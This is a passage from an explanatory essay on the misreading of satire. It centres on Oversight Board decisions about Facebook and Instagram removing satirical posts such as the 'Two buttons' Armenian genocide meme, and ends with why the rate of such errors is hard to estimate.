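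The case is still relevant to satire because she used some of the clues on Booth's list, including impossible facts and a direct warning from the author, and neither of these stopped the chatbots. The answers don't show whether the chatbots learned about the disease in training or from a web search. The answers appeared within months of the posts, so a web search is at least plausible.

### The "two buttons" meme

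Reports about deployed AI systems mostly concern false facts like these. Content moderation provides a clearer case of someone mistaking a satirist's values, although the moderators in the best-documented example were people. The Oversight Board, an independent body that can overrule Facebook's decisions about posts, described that example in its decision on the "Two buttons" meme (2021).

In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating man has to choose between two red buttons. The user had replaced the man's face with a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". The joke depends on the contradiction between denying that an atrocity happened and claiming that its victims deserved it.

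Two moderators agreed that the post broke the rules but disagreed about which one. Facebook removed it for cruelty to victims, then reclassified it as hate speech after the user appealed. The company judged the buttons separately, finding that the denial of the genocide did not break its rules but that the other statement attacked Armenians by calling them criminals. A program that extracts values one sentence at a time would make the same mistake, because the contradiction appears only when the buttons are read together.

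Facebook allowed people to repeat hate speech in order to condemn it, but only if they made their intention clear. It argued that the sweating man might be embracing the statements as easily as condemning them. Facebook was unsure whether the user hated Armenians, and its policy let it remove a post whose intention was unclear. Moderators may have good reasons to resolve doubt that way when a post could cause harm, but someone who did the same when recording people's values would count unclear statements as endorsements.

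A majority of the Board thought the intention was clear and ordered Facebook to restore the post. They considered the two statements together, along with the flag, the Turkish government's position on the genocide and the cartoon's usual purpose of exposing contradictions. They also considered the "thinking face" emoji before the cartoon, which people often use sarcastically. A minority thought the user might agree with the statements. They accepted that satire can be ambiguous, but thought it should be clear whether its target is the Turkish government or the Armenian people. The majority observed that satire loses some of its force if people have to declare what they mean, which is in effect a reply to Nathan Poe's request for a winking smiley.

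Facebook's position on satire was confusing. When the Board took up the case, the company stated in *Oversight Board Selects Case on a Comment Related to the Armenian People* (2021) that it did not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire". Yet it had an exception for satire that criticised people or opinions, which it had disclosed in a civil rights audit but left out of its public rules. The Board asked Facebook to publish the exception and to give moderators more time and access to local experts.

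Facebook's parent company, since renamed Meta, later added satire to its public rules but still made a similar mistake. In July 2023, an Instagram user posted an invented conversation in which someone defends Hitler and the Ku Klux Klan and Elon Musk replies, "Looking into this". The user was criticising Musk for engaging with extremists, but Meta removed the post under its rules against supporting dangerous organisations. It restored the post only after the Oversight Board raised the case. In *Elon Musk Satire* (2024), the Board said that Meta claimed to have improved how it assesses satire but had published nothing that would let anyone verify this.

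Satire can be wrongly removed without a value inversion. In August 2024, Facebook took down a *Dumb and Dumber* film poster edited to show the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz. The Washington Examiner's *Meta Oversight Board greenlights ‘satirical’ image of Harris-Walz removed by platform* reports that Facebook had treated the image as derogatory and sexualised. Meta's Oversight Board disagreed, and in *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) called it a "commonplace satirical image". The dispute was about whether the mockery broke a rule, and nobody seems to have mistaken the poster for an endorsement.

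According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025), the company began letting users explain their posts when they appeal, on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November, partly so that they could point out that a post was satire. Moderators can then read the author's own account of what he meant, which readers of Defoe's pamphlet lacked. However, users can give this explanation only after the platform has removed the post, and someone who sincerely supports an extremist could also claim to be joking.

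These cases don't show how often systems misread satire. Meta received more than 7.3 million appeals in February 2024, but that total covers every kind of post, and the Board reviews only a few cases that it selects. Google reported content policy violations in fewer than one in 7 million searches with an AI Overview, but an overview can misread a joke without breaking any policy. Screenshots are also a poor sample, because people share the funniest ones and, according to Google, many of those shared in May 2024 were fake. Estimating that rate would require a random sample of the satirical texts a system had processed, including those it read correctly.
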